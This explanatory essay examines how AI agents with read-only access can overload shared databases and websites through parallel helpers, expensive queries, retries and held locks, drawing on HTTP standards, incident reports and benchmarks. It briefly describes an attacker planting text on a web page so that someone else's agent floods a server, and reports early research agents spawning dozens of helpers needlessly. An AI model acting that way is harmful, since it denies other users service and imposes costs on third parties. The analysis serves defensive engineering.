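# How AI agents with read-only access can overload shared systems

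## What read-only access allows and what it leaves open

Suppose a historian gives an AI agent read-only access to a public database and asks it to look up the birthplaces of forty thousand scientists. The agent sends many queries at once, and each one makes the database search many records. For the next hour, everyone else who uses the database waits longer for answers or gets none.

The agent stayed within its permissions the whole time. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until it stops or is stopped. Read-only access is permission to retrieve data from a system but not to create, change or delete it. The database is a shared system, which means that many parties use its capacity at once. Websites, programming interfaces and software registries are also shared systems. For that hour the database lost availability, meaning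 that it no longer answered its legitimate users correctly and in time. Engineers call the underlying state resource exhaustion, in which demand has used up a limited resource such as processor time, memory, connections, bandwidth or someone's budget.

### The agent loop and its permissions

An AI agent runs on a short loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The program combines the user's request with instructions and a list of available tools in a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command or searching the web. If it requests a tool call, the program carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final message.

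One turn, the stretch between a user's message and the agent's reply, can include hundreds of tool calls. Bolin worries that this could exhaust the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. When the history passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in and continues. The software thus avoids the most obvious limit on the bare loop, which is on the agent's own side. Information about the health of the system being read enters the loop only if a tool's result includes an error.

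A single tool call can also send many requests. Codex, for example, has a tool that runs commands on the user's computer, and where the settings allow network access, one command can start a script that fetches ten thousand pages.

Permissions are handled both in the agent's own software and in the external tools it uses. Codex precedes the user's request with a message describing the sandbox, the restricted environment in which commands run, including which folders the agent may write to and what network access it has. Bolin adds that this sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool. External tools are often connected to a model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Tools provided by MCP servers must enforce their own guardrails.

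Access can also be limited in the system that holds the data. A database owner can let an account run queries but not alter rows. A website owner can restrict the method, the word at the start of every web request that states what the client wants. GET fetches a page, PUT replaces it, and DELETE removes it. If the owner allows only GET at some address, the server answers a DELETE sent there with the code 405, "Method Not Allowed", and a list of the methods that would work. This is the more reliable of the two arrangements because it holds even if the agent's makers made a mistake.

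But both kinds of check apply to one request at a time, and the result depends only on the type of request, so the ten-thousandth GET in an hour passes just as the first did.

### What a ban on writing protects

Computer security traditionally has three aims: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to see data can see it. Integrity means that data stays correct and nobody changes it without authority. Availability means that people can use a system when they need it, and this is what the historian's agent damaged.

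Withholding write permission mostly protects integrity. It does little for confidentiality, since data leaks through reading. It gives some protection to availability, because the agent cannot delete a table that other users need. But it does not limit requests per minute or processor time, so it is at least debatable whether "read-only" should count as a safety category.

Official advice on agents also treats permissions and load separately. In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts urge organisations to give each agent the least privilege its task requires, because privileges "directly determine the level of risk" an agent can introduce. That reasoning suits the agencies' example, in which an intruder uses a procurement agent's broad access to finance systems and contracts to approve payments. It applies much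 less well to load, because an account with access to only one table can still keep the table's server busy. The agencies do recommend controls on how much an agent consumes, including rate limits (caps on requests per unit of time), but they put this advice under performance monitoring. An organisation that followed only the advice on privileges could restrict what an agent can access without limiting how much it reads.

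### What "safe" means on the web

Web standards call read-only requests "safe". The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, defines the term in *rfc9110*, its 2022 specification of HTTP, the protocol that browsers and most programming interfaces use. A method is safe if its defined meaning is "essentially read-only", meaning that the client does not request or expect any change of state on the server. GET is safe, as are HEAD, which fetches a description of a page without the page, and the diagnostic methods OPTIONS and TRACE.

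The definition of a safe method also covers load. "Reasonable use" of one is not expected to cause harm, loss of property or "unusual burden on the origin server", but the IETF gives no figure for what counts as reasonable. A single GET request will nearly always qualify. Forty thousand in an hour may not, even though the method is the same, depending on the server and what each request retrieves.

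Most servers write a line in a log file for every request. The IETF considers this safe even though the log storage "might become full and cause the server to fail", because the client did not ask for the log entry and cannot be held accountable for it. A server can therefore crash even if every request it received was safe. The term classifies requests by what the client wanted done, regardless of their effect on the machine.

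The IETF drew the line there so that automated programs could retrieve pages, and caches could fetch them in advance, "without fear of causing harm". A search engine could hardly work if following a link might delete something. Some sites do have such links, with addresses ending in, for example, "page?do=delete", and the IETF requires the site owner to disable the action for safe methods. It also advises anyone who runs a robot to include a contact e-mail address in its requests, so that site owners can reach a person when the robot sends too many. This safeguard depends on someone at each end having time to write and answer e-mail, which seems optimistic when a program can send thousands of requests in an hour.

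*The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) has since added a method to the safe category, for queries too long or awkward to fit into a web address. The client sends the query as the content of the request, in a format the server accepts, which could be SQL, the standard language of databases. Many sites had been using POST for this, but a POST request may change something, so a cautious program could not simply repeat one that failed. With QUERY, software may repeat the request automatically after a broken connection. The paper's security section discusses logs, caches and browser checks but does not single out load. A QUERY request counts as safe whether its SQL takes the server almost no time or keeps it busy for minutes.

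### Timeouts and the 429 reply

All of this traffic has the same form. A client, such as a browser, a script or an agent's tool, sends a request with a method, an address and some descriptive fields. The server responds with a three-digit status code and usually some content. A code of 200 means the request worked, and 503 means the service is unavailable.

A timeout occurs when a client stops waiting for a response, and the client learns little from it about what happened to the request. The request may never have arrived, the server may have finished the work but the response got lost on the way back, or the server may still be working. The last case burdens a shared system most, because the server keeps using capacity to produce an answer that nobody will read.

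A server can also refuse a request outright. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines the reply 429, "Too Many Requests", for a user who has sent too many requests in a given amount of time. The reply should explain the condition, and it may include a Retry-After field with the length of the wait. In the paper's example, a site allows each logged-in user fifty requests an hour, and the reply gives a wait of 3,600 seconds.

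Nottingham and Fielding leave it to the server's owner to decide how to identify a user and how to count requests. The owner might identify users by login or by cookie, and might count requests for one page or across a group of servers. These choices hardly matter for a person with one browser. They matter more when one person runs twenty agents, or when a company's machines send requests on behalf of thousands of customers, because a cap "per user" can then mean very different amounts of traffic.

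The 429 code is also optional, because answering every surplus request with a 429 uses server resources. Nottingham and Fielding suggest that dropping connections may be more appropriate in that case, though a dropped connection gives the client no explanation and no waiting time.

The effect of a 429 ("Too Many Requests") response on an agent depends on the software between the model and the server. The tool's own code may catch the error and wait, in which case the model never receives it. Otherwise, the error is added to the end of the prompt, and the model generates its next action from there, which could be either to wait or to send the same request again.

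### Crawlers, fetchers and agents

Much of the evidence about automated reading concerns programs that are not, or may not be, agents. A crawler collects pages in bulk, for instance for a search index or training data, and follows links by rules its operator set beforehand. A fetcher retrieves a page when a user's question or an agent's task calls for it. An agent's next request depends on how its model interpreted the last result. The three overlap because an agent can read pages through a fetcher, and an agent that can run code could write and start a small crawler.

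Google keeps a list of "user-triggered fetchers", which generally ignore robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner sets out what automated programs may collect, because a user asked for the page. In March 2026 Google added Google-Agent to the list, for agents on its own infrastructure that navigate the web and perform actions at a user's request. It now lists the IP addresses of user-triggered agents together with those of the fetchers. Ignoring robots.txt on these grounds is reasonable when a user wants one page, but an agent that opens three hundred pages to answer one question is also acting at a user's request, and to the site it looks much more like a crawler.

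Site owners can see little about who is sending requests beyond network addresses, the pattern of requests and the name the client gives in the User-Agent field, which may be false. So they tend to describe clients in broad terms. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), for example, traces timeouts for many users of a public query service to "scrapers", without recording whether any of these were agents.

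A figure for "bot traffic" can overstate or understate the traffic from AI agents, because it includes crawlers that no language model controls and may miss agents that use an ordinary browser and look like human users. Evidence about crawlers still helps explain how agents can overload a server, since ten thousand resource-heavy queries slow it down whoever sent them. But it is a poor guide to how often agents cause overloads.

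### Accident and attack

A denial-of-service attack is a deliberate attempt to make a system unavailable, often by flooding it with requests. The historian's agent caused the same symptoms, though nobody intended it to. For read-only agents, accidental overload is the more basic problem because it can happen without an attacker.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners cover both deliberate and accidental overload. They warn of "sponge attacks", which deliberately use up computing time, memory or calls to programming interfaces, though the target they describe is the agent system itself and not a database that it reads. They also sketch a scenario in which a small coordination flaw causes several agents to keep replanning and handing each other ambiguous subtasks, so that tool calls multiply until resources run short. A malicious tool may then become involved, but only after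 the system is already under strain. The agencies offer this scenario as an illustration and cite no incident behind it, so it is evidence only of what security specialists think plausible.

In mixed cases, the malicious intent and the traffic come from different parties. For example, an attacker could plant text on a web page that causes someone else's benign agent to send a flood of requests.

During an overload, the distinction between an attack and a mistake may not help the server's owner much. Nottingham and Fielding cover attacks and heavy use in the same sentence, with the same advice about dropping connections. The distinction matters more for what happens next. An attacker who receives a 429 response has good reason to switch addresses and continue, whereas an operator whose agent overloaded a database by mistake will usually want it to stop, and can often fix the fault in the agent's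 code once they are told about it.

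## How reading uses up a shared system's capacity

One of the historian's forty thousand queries is for a scientist's birthplace. The answer is only a few words long, but producing it ties up several of the system's resources.

The agent's tool first opens a connection. Each open connection uses some memory and a file descriptor (the operating system's handle for an open file or network link), and a machine has a limited supply of both. Many databases also cap the number of connections. Zhang (2026) reports in *Scaling PostgreSQL to power 800 million ChatGPT users* that each of OpenAI's database servers has a cap of 5,000, and that "connection storms" have used up all available connections in past incidents. A server with no free connections turns new users away even if its processor is mostly idle.

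The request then waits for a free worker, a slot in the server's software that handles one request at a time (engineers usually call it a thread). The worker first checks the cache, a store of recent answers in fast memory. If the answer is there, the request uses very little capacity. Otherwise the worker sends a query to the database and waits. The database uses processor time to find and combine rows, memory to hold intermediate results, and disk capacity to read whatever isn't in memory. Sending the reply then uses bandwidth. The worker usually stays occupied throughout, even while it waits.

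A shortage of one resource can also cause a shortage of another. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from Google's book on running large services, describes one such chain. A server short of processor time handles requests more slowly, so more of them are in progress at once and they take up more memory. That leaves less memory for the cache, so more requests go through to the database, which then runs out of processor time or workers. Google thinks engineers are unlikely to work out the whole chain during the outage.

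### Waiting times near full capacity

A system slows down well before it is full. The simplest model in queueing theory has a single server and requests that arrive at random moments. Let λ be the average number of arrivals per second, and μ the number of requests the server could finish per second if it were never idle. The mean time a request spends in the system, including its wait, is then

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

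The formula takes only a few steps to derive. A new request finds, on average, L others in the system. The server has to finish those and then the new one, at an average of 1/μ seconds each, so W = (L + 1)/μ. In the long run L also equals λW, because λ requests arrive each second and each stays for W seconds. Putting λW in place of L gives μW = λW + 1, and the formula follows. (The first step assumes that service times vary in a particular random way, the exponential distribution, under which a half-finished request takes as long to complete, on average, as a fresh one.)

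For a server that can finish 100 requests a second, the results are:

| Arrivals per second | Mean time in the system | Mean number of requests in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 ms | 1 |
| 90 | 100 ms | 9 |
| 99 | 1 second | 99 |

Increasing arrivals from 50 to 90 adds 80 milliseconds to the average request, which few people would notice. Going from 90 to 99 adds another 900 milliseconds. At 100, the average never stabilizes, and the queue keeps growing as long as requests keep coming.

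The effect of an agent that sends nine requests a second therefore depends on how busy the server already is. On the half-loaded server, it raises the mean time from 20 to about 24 milliseconds. On the server that already has 90 arrivals a second, it makes everyone's requests take ten times as long.

Unlike the model, most real systems have many workers, which keeps waits short until the load is fairly high. Most also limit the length of the queue and reject requests when it is full. A long queue can still add a lot of delay. Google gives the example of a server whose queue holds ten times as many requests as it has workers. If each request takes 100 milliseconds of work, a request that joins a nearly full queue takes 1.1 seconds, including one second of waiting. Agents probably make waits longer than the formula predicts, because it assumes that requests arrive at random moments, while an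 agent's script may send two hundred at once.

Overload can also reduce a service's capacity. In another of Google's hypothetical examples, a service runs well at 10,000 requests a second and starts to crash at 11,000. Cutting the traffic to 9,000 would almost certainly not bring it back, because most of its servers are down and the few that restart receive all the requests. If a tenth of the servers are healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the service can recover. An outage can therefore outlast the burst of reads that caused it.

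### Cost matters more than count

The relation L = λW derived above is called Little's law, and it holds for practically any stable system, whatever the pattern of arrivals. It also applies to workers, so the average number of busy workers equals the number of requests per second times the number of seconds each request holds a worker.

Suppose a server has 40 workers and receives 100 requests a second. An ordinary request takes 0.05 seconds, so 5 workers are busy on average. If one request in a hundred is a heavy one that takes 10 seconds, the ordinary requests occupy 99 × 0.05 = 4.95 workers and the heavy ones occupy 1 × 10 = 10, about 15 in total. With four heavy requests in a hundred, the server needs 96 × 0.05 + 4 × 10 = 44.8 workers, more than the 40 it has. The queue then grows, and people whose requests take only 0.05 seconds have to wait in it.

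The server received 100 requests a second in all three cases, so anyone monitoring only the request count would have seen no change. The same server could handle 800 ordinary requests a second, but each heavy request holds a worker for as long as 200 ordinary ones. At 100 requests a second, the server becomes overloaded when about 3.5% of them are heavy. An agent that sends four heavy requests a second can therefore do more damage than one that sends 400 ordinary ones.

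Google gives a larger example of the same effect. A service with 1,000 workers receives 1,000 requests a second, each taking a tenth of a second, so about 100 workers are busy. Then 5% of the requests stop completing, and each holds its worker until a deadline of 100 seconds. The stuck requests alone would need 5,000 workers, five times as many as the service has, so about 80% of all requests fail although only 5% were faulty.

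Google's engineers learned "the hard way" that queries per second is often a poor measure of capacity, according to *Handling Overload*, another chapter of the book. Counting the items each request reads did not work reliably either. They recommend measuring capacity directly in resources, and find that processor time is enough in most cases. This advice is based on experience rather than a controlled study, but few organisations have had more opportunity to test it.

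The requests that overload a system can be hard to identify, even afterwards. Wikimedia's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025) describes a day of high load and lag at the public query service for Wikidata, a free database of facts. The engineers saw no "blatantly abusive traffic" with their usual tools, so they searched the logs for bad queries. They banned one client that had a generic name and seemed to send only malformed queries, but could not tell whether the ban helped. They did not establish the cause, and the report does not link the incident to an AI agent.

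### Rarely read pages

Caches work because most people want the same things. Wikipedia's readers mostly get a popular article from a copy in a nearby data centre. An article that nobody has requested for a while has to come from the core data centre, according to a Wikimedia Foundation account reprinted in The Signpost (2025), the newspaper of Wikipedia's editors. Slides that Wikimedia presented in 2025 show that the cache often serves people's requests, while crawlers reach the core data centre more often because they visit any address, including those of unpopular pages.

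Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation found bots accounted for about 35% of pageviews but 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic. If the two percentages count traffic in comparable ways, a bot's pageview accounts for about three and a half times as much resource-intensive traffic as a person's. These measurements come from a real system, but they apply to agents only if agents read in the same scattered way.

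There is some reason to think AI agents request many pages that few others read. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites, describes the "AI crawlers" on its network in *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era*, and it counts fetchers among them. Crawls for search and crawls for training both produce long runs of requests for such pages, and training crawls have an especially high share of unique addresses. Most of the traffic in Cloudflare's sample was for training, so the evidence on question-answering is thinner.

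A small increase in such traffic can greatly increase the load on the database. Suppose a site receives 1,000 requests a second and its cache answers 95% of them, so 50 a second reach the database. An agent then adds 100 requests a second for records that nobody else has read lately. Total traffic rises by 10%, but the load on the database triples, from 50 to 150 requests a second. If the cache is full, the agent's records may also push out popular ones, causing more misses.

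Zhang lists widespread cache misses among the causes of several database overloads at OpenAI. The company now uses a lock so that when many requests miss the same item at once, only one fetches it from the database and the others wait for the result. This works well when a cache fails and thousands of users want the same popular items. It would do little about the historian's agent, whose forty thousand misses are each for a different record.

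### Searches, joins and scans

The work a database does to answer a query depends mostly on how many rows it must examine, which can be far more than the number it returns. Looking up one scientist by an identification number is quick because the database keeps an index, a sorted structure like the index of a book. Counting the scientists whose biographies mention Vienna may require a full-table scan, in which the database reads every row, even though the result is a single number. A join matches the rows of one table with those of another, and each additional table can multiply the work. The work can also multiply with each step in a graph query, which follows links from item to item. If every person in a database has links to twenty others, there are 8,000 three-step paths from any one person.

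OpenAI has had outages from queries like these. Zhang describes one that joined 12 tables, and says that spikes in its volume caused past high-severity incidents. He warns that a few resource-intensive queries can bring down the entire service. Agents did not cause these incidents. Zhang traces many of the problem queries to frameworks that generate SQL automatically from a programmer's code, and advises engineers to review what these produce. An agent with database access poses a similar risk, because it also writes SQL that often nobody checks before it runs.

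Agents also send expensive queries because they often start without knowing how the database is organised. Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, recorded how OpenAI's o3 model approached 22 tasks that each required combining data from two databases. The model attempted each task twice, and about half the attempts gave a correct answer. Each attempt used 12.67 SQL queries on average. Of these, only 1.26 addressed the whole question, 4.28 addressed part of it, 3.44 explored tables and 3.56 examined particular columns, for example to see which values occurred there. When the researchers gave the model hints, such as which column held the relevant information, the average fell by 18% to 10.38 queries.

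Thirteen queries is not many, and a human analyst new to the database might need as many. The figures also don't measure how hard each query was to answer. Still, listing the distinct values in a column of a very large table can mean a full scan, and an agent that does not know the table's size may not think to ask for a sample. Agents probably also repeat a lot of work. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues had a small model write 50 independent answers to each problem in a standard SQL test. When they broke the queries down into their component operations, the distinct ones often made up less than 10–20% of the total. The rest were repeats, and a database could in principle have run each distinct operation once and shared the result.

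Even tiny exploratory queries may cause trouble in large numbers. *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (2025) argues that the database can rarely reuse earlier work because each query uses new tables or columns. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, keeps track of its tables in an internal catalogue, and the paper adds that hundreds of these queries at once would compete for access to it. The argument is plausible and is based on how databases work.

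### How a read holds up other work in PostgreSQL

A read can also get in the way of other users without consuming much of anything. PostgreSQL avoids most conflicts between readers and writers by keeping several versions of a row. When someone updates a row, the database writes a new version and keeps the old one, so that a query already under way still sees consistent data. A maintenance job named VACUUM later clears out the old versions. But as PostgreSQL's *Routine Vacuuming* explains, it may not remove a version that some transaction could still see. (A transaction is a series of operations that the database treats as a unit.)

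One long read can therefore delay the cleanup. In an example from CYBERTEC, a PostgreSQL consultancy, VACUUM finds 50,000 dead row versions but can't remove any of them because an older transaction is still open. The cut-off for removal is the oldest active transaction in the database, so a slow report on one table can also delay cleanup of others. An article on Habr, a technology site, concludes that reports running for hours don't work well with frequently updated tables. While cleanup is delayed, the tables grow, and later queries have to scan past the dead versions to reach the live ones.

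In principle, an agent that leaves a session open long enough could stop all writes. PostgreSQL numbers its transactions from a limited supply, and VACUUM has to process every table at least once every two billion transactions to make old numbers safe to reuse. If VACUUM falls too far behind, the database refuses new transactions that write but still accepts reads. A database with 1,000 writing transactions a second takes about 23 days to reach two billion, and warnings appear well before then. The agent would have to leave the session open for weeks while nobody looked at the logs, which seems unlikely but not impossible.

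Locks cause a much faster problem. Every ordinary read takes a weak lock on the tables it uses, which PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking* calls ACCESS SHARE. It conflicts with only one other lock, ACCESS EXCLUSIVE, which many changes to a table's structure require. If an engineer tries to make such a change during a long read, the change has to wait. Later reads of that table then wait behind the change, even though they could have run alongside the first read. By default, they can wait indefinitely.

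In January 2015, a slow read and a change to database tables together made the payments company GoCardless's API unavailable for about 15 seconds. Sinjakli recounts in *Zero-downtime Postgres migrations* that the engineers thought the change was harmless because the tables they were altering were empty. When they later repeated it on a backup, it took a few hundred milliseconds. But the change also needed an exclusive lock on some of the company's busiest tables, which the empty ones referred to. A slow read was running on one of these, so the change had to wait, and customers' requests queued behind it and timed out. In a conference talk that June, Sinjakli (2015) reduced the sequence to three statements: a slow query that lists customers, which a read-only account could have sent; a command that adds a column; and an ordinary lookup of one payment, which hangs.

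Even a fast read can block a table, because PostgreSQL normally holds a lock until the transaction ends. Sinjakli warns about the developer who opens a transaction, runs a quick query and goes to make a cup of tea. If an agent's database tool keeps a transaction open between calls, one quick query could block a table for as long as the agent is busy with something else, and the model may take a while just to choose its next action. Owners can limit this by setting a timeout that closes idle transactions.

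### When the shortage is money

Cloud data warehouses, which store company data for analysis, can often add computing power on demand, so excessive reading may produce a large bill instead of an outage. *Pre-Execution Query Slot-Time Prediction in Cloud Data Warehouses* (2026) compares how the main services charge. Google's BigQuery bills each query by the amount of data it scans, or sells reserved computing capacity. Amazon Redshift charges for the hours that machines are available, and Snowflake charges by warehouse size and query duration. In each case the bill depends on how the query runs, which nobody knows precisely in advance, although BigQuery's planner can estimate how much data a query will scan.

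*Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on company data tasks, measured the cost of agents' queries. The experiments ran on BigQuery at $6.25 per tebibyte scanned (about 1.1 trillion bytes), with 210 runs for each model. Each query could scan at most 20 gibibytes, at a cost of about 12 cents, but there was no limit on the number of queries. Most runs were cheap, but a minority repeatedly scanned close to the maximum. The most expensive of these, by a model named Muse Spark 1.3, cost $11.36, which takes more than ninety queries even at the 12-cent maximum.

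The eleven-dollar warehouse bill was small, but it was of the same order as the bill for the models themselves, so an operator who budgets only for the model would miss a comparable expense. Choosing a cheaper model does not necessarily help, because the cheaper models spent proportionally far more on BigQuery. Gemini 3.8 Flash sent mostly small queries, spread over 197 calls to the model, and 41% of its warehouse spending went on tasks where it scored below 5 out of 100. This controlled study capped every query, and a company that sets no such cap could be charged much more for a single careless scan.

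The effect of an agent's queries depends on the company's contract. If the company pays per query, other users may notice nothing until the invoice arrives or the account reaches a spending limit. If it has reserved a fixed amount of capacity, the agent's queries use up part of it, and colleagues have to wait in the queue as they would with an ordinary database.

### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

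On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and the video service Sora were degraded or unavailable for more than four hours. OpenAI's account, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, attributes the outage to a new monitoring service. The monitoring service was conventional software, not an agent, so the outage is evidence about the effects of load but not about how agents act.

OpenAI runs its products on hundreds of clusters, which are groups of machines managed by software called Kubernetes. In each cluster, a "control plane" keeps track of what runs where, and other machines serve users. The new service was meant to collect detailed measurements from the control plane, but its configuration made every machine in a cluster send the control plane demanding operations at the same time. Each operation also took more work in a larger cluster. If that growth was proportional, a cluster with ten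 times as many machines had a hundred times the load, because ten times as many machines were sending operations that each took ten times as much work. That would help explain why a test on a smaller cluster had shown no problem.

These operations were most likely reads, but the published record does not confirm it. The service existed to gather information, and the load from these operations grew with the size of the cluster, which fits requests to list everything in it. OpenAI describes them only as "resource-intensive Kubernetes API operations" and does not list them. A commentator at ahmet.im describes the service as "scraping" data from the control plane, which implies reading, but that is one engineer's interpretation of the same text.

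Before the launch, the engineers checked how much processor time and memory the new service would use in each cluster, but not how much work it would create for the control plane. An agent's operator could easily make the same mistake by monitoring only the agent's resource use and not the database's.

Two other features of the system made the outage worse. OpenAI's services need the control plane to look up each other's network addresses. Each machine kept copies of recent addresses, so everything seemed to work at first, and the rollout continued while the copies expired over the next 20 minutes. The engineers received alerts at 3:13 p.m. and identified the cause by 3:16, just as the first customers noticed problems. But they needed the control plane to remove the monitoring service, and it was too overloaded for them to access.

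OpenAI's engineers simultaneously shrank the clusters, blocked network access to the administrative interface to prevent new resource-heavy requests, and added servers to work through the backlog. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38. Some took longer because many services, once they could restart, downloaded what they needed at the same moment and used up the available capacity again. Those downloads are the only part of the load that OpenAI's account clearly describes as reading.

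## How one task becomes thousands of requests

In OpenAI's outage, a single configuration made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive requests at the same time. An agent can similarly multiply requests by starting other agents. A task's fan-out is the number of requests or helper agents it sets off.

Suppose the historian now wants to know what became of twenty mathematicians who left Vienna in the 1930s. A lead agent splits the question into twenty, one for each mathematician, and hands each to a helper (developers usually say "sub-agent"). The helper runs a few searches, opens the promising results, follows links to obituaries and university archives, and then opens more pages to check the dates. If each helper reads 30 pages, the total is

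1 task × 20 helpers × 30 page reads = 600 requests

If 1,000 people start tasks of this size at once, their agents send 600,000 requests.

The total can easily be higher. A helper that opens pages in a full browser also loads their images and scripts. With twenty such files per page, the historian's 600 reads become 12,600 requests. If each helper starts twenty more that read 30 pages each, that adds 12,000 reads. Retrying failed calls adds more requests.

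Helpers also send the requests in less time. The server in the queueing example can finish 100 requests a second and already receives 90. A single agent that spends three seconds on each page would need half an hour for 600 pages on this server, and would raise the mean time per request from 100 to about 103 milliseconds. Twenty helpers working at the same pace would finish in 90 seconds, but together they would send almost seven requests a second and raise the mean time to 300 milliseconds.

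Helpers limit the load if each one waits for a reply before sending its next request. Twenty such helpers have at most twenty requests in progress, and they slow down when the server does. This limit fails if helpers give up on slow requests and send new ones, and it doesn't stop other people from starting new tasks.

Most tasks also spread their reads over many sites. But if 5% of the 600,000 requests reach the same site within five minutes, that site receives 100 requests a second, which is the most the server in the example can handle.

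### Anthropic's research system

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, June 2025) describes a system in which a lead agent plans the research and starts helpers that search in parallel. The lead agent then reads their findings and decides whether to start more helpers.

Early versions of Anthropic's system started 50 helpers for simple questions. Some agents kept searching the web for sources that did not exist, and helpers distracted each other with too many updates. Anthropic says agents are bad at judging how much effort a question deserves, so its engineers wrote rules into the prompt. A simple factual question now gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, whereas 50 helpers making ten calls each would have made 500. A direct comparison gets two to four helpers with 10 to 15 calls each, or at most 60 calls in total. Only complex research gets more than ten helpers.

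The engineers also had the lead agent give its helpers more detailed instructions. When it told them only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The lead agent now tells each helper what to look for, which sources to use and where its task ends.

All these rules are text in a prompt, so a model can fail to follow them. Anthropic doesn't say how often the early failures happened or what load they put on the websites. Its account shows that an agent can start far too many helpers without an attacker or a software fault, but it doesn't document an outage.

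Anthropic had good reasons to keep the helpers. The system did 90.2% better than a single agent on the company's internal research test, and parallel work cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. The system also used about fifteen times as many model tokens (the units of text a language model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat. The operator pays for those tokens, so it has some incentive to use fewer helpers, but it doesn't pay the costs its requests impose on websites.

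### How large fan-outs are in practice

Twenty parallel searches is a realistic number for research agents. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) measured an average of 20.1 search-and-summarise operations running at once in Open Deep Research, an open-source agent. Other systems allow many more helpers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists the maximums that the Chinese company Moonshot has published for its Kimi models, which are 100 helpers and 1,500 steps for K2.5, and 300 helpers and 4,000 steps for K2.6. At those maximums, each helper averages 13 to 15 steps, fewer than the 30 page reads in the example, and some of the steps are not reads.

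In ordinary use, agents make far fewer requests on average. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 24 hours of traffic from agents used by real customers. A question-answering agent made 373,678 web searches in 141,376 sessions, or about 2.6 per session. An office assistant fetched 4,389 web pages in the 2,386 sessions in which it fetched any, or about 1.8 per session. The historian's task would fetch as many pages as 326 average office sessions of this kind. A website's load may therefore depend heavily on a few very large tasks, which can't be seen in an average.

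Read-only access may encourage fan-out. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a programming agent whose helpers initially had the same tools as the main agent and conflicted with it when both tried to update the same to-do list. The developers then restricted each helper to the tools for its role, so the one that explores code can only read. If the main agent requests several helpers in one response, the software runs them in parallel. Read-only helpers cannot overwrite each other's work, so a developer has less reason to run them one at a time.

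Some prompts recommend this approach. *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of how well agents delegate work, includes instructions with examples of when to use helpers. One example tells the agent to handle a read-only check of five web pages by sending out a "swarm" of helpers, with the same instructions for each address. Five requests are harmless, but an agent could use the same pattern for five thousand addresses.

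An agent can also send parallel requests without helpers. *W&D* (2026) has one agent plan several tool calls in a single step, and argues that this avoids wasted calls because the same reasoning produces all the calls. Separate helpers can't see what the others are about to request unless the system shares that information.

### Agentic speculation

Some of the extra requests come from agents that don't yet know what they need. Liu and colleagues, the Berkeley researchers who counted o3's database queries, call this "agentic speculation", or "high-throughput, exploratory querying to identify the best course of action". It covers finding out what a database contains and trying out possible answers. In their example, a group of agents trying to explain why profits from coffee beans fell in Berkeley can test far more explanations than a human analyst would. Liu and colleagues say one agent could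 in theory send hundreds or thousands of requests a second, but they did not observe such a rate.

Speculation wastes requests, but it makes agents more likely to get the right answer. This was tested on BIRD, a standard test of turning questions into SQL. In one version, several agents each attempted the problem independently and another agent picked an answer. In the other, a single agent kept sending queries until it was satisfied. More requests raised the success rate in both versions, by between 14% and 70%. An agent's operator who cares about correct answers therefore has a reason to allow more requests, at least when the database belongs to someone else.

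The Berkeley researchers found that distinct operations often made up less than 10–20% of the total, but they measured this across 50 independent attempts at the same problem, which naturally overlap a lot. The historian's twenty helpers each research a different mathematician, so they would probably share much less, perhaps only the searches for how an archive is organised. The Berkeley figure therefore likely overstates the repetition when agents divide a question up.

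A single agent can repeat itself too. *Semantics Delivery Network* (2026) ran a research agent on a copy of Wikipedia with 3.2 million pages. After the first query of a task, 30.5% of the agent's queries were exact repeats of earlier ones. Among the remaining queries, 32–55% of the passages returned were ones the agent had already retrieved. The agent's model had only seven billion parameters, and a stronger one might keep better track of what it has read.

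### Sharing the work

Liu and colleagues propose a database that handles such queries together. Agents would send "probes", which are queries with a short note on their purpose and on how exact the answer must be. The database could run an operation once for all the agents that need it, give a rough answer to an agent that is still exploring, and skip a query that would add nothing new. It could also warn an agent that a query would take a lot of computing power and suggest, for example, looking at California alone before the whole country.

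A shared memory would store what earlier agents had learned about the data, so that later agents would not have to work it out again. The researchers point out that stored information can go out of date and lead a later agent to a wrong answer, and that sharing answers between agents that work for different people can reveal private information. The whole design is a research proposal, so no one has measured how much load it would remove.

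A cache for tool results is simpler, and Chang and colleagues tested one on their recorded traffic. In the question-answering agent's traffic, 27% of distinct queries occurred more than once, and these accounted for 67.3% of all searches. That means about 55% of searches repeated one from earlier in the day. Keeping each result for ten minutes eliminated 35.2% of these repeats, or roughly a fifth of all searches.

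But this cache only recognises queries with identical wording. *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* argues that such caches miss many chances to reuse results, because agents can word the same request differently. A reused result can also be wrong. *TwinHash* (2026) tested a cache that compared only the inputs of a call and never checked whether the result had changed. Its error rate was between 18% and 100% for several kinds of call, including web searches and code written by a model. The same shell command, for instance, gave a different result in a different software project. Storing results for a shorter time reduces the risk that they are outdated, but sends more requests to the server.

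### Same task, same sources, same moment

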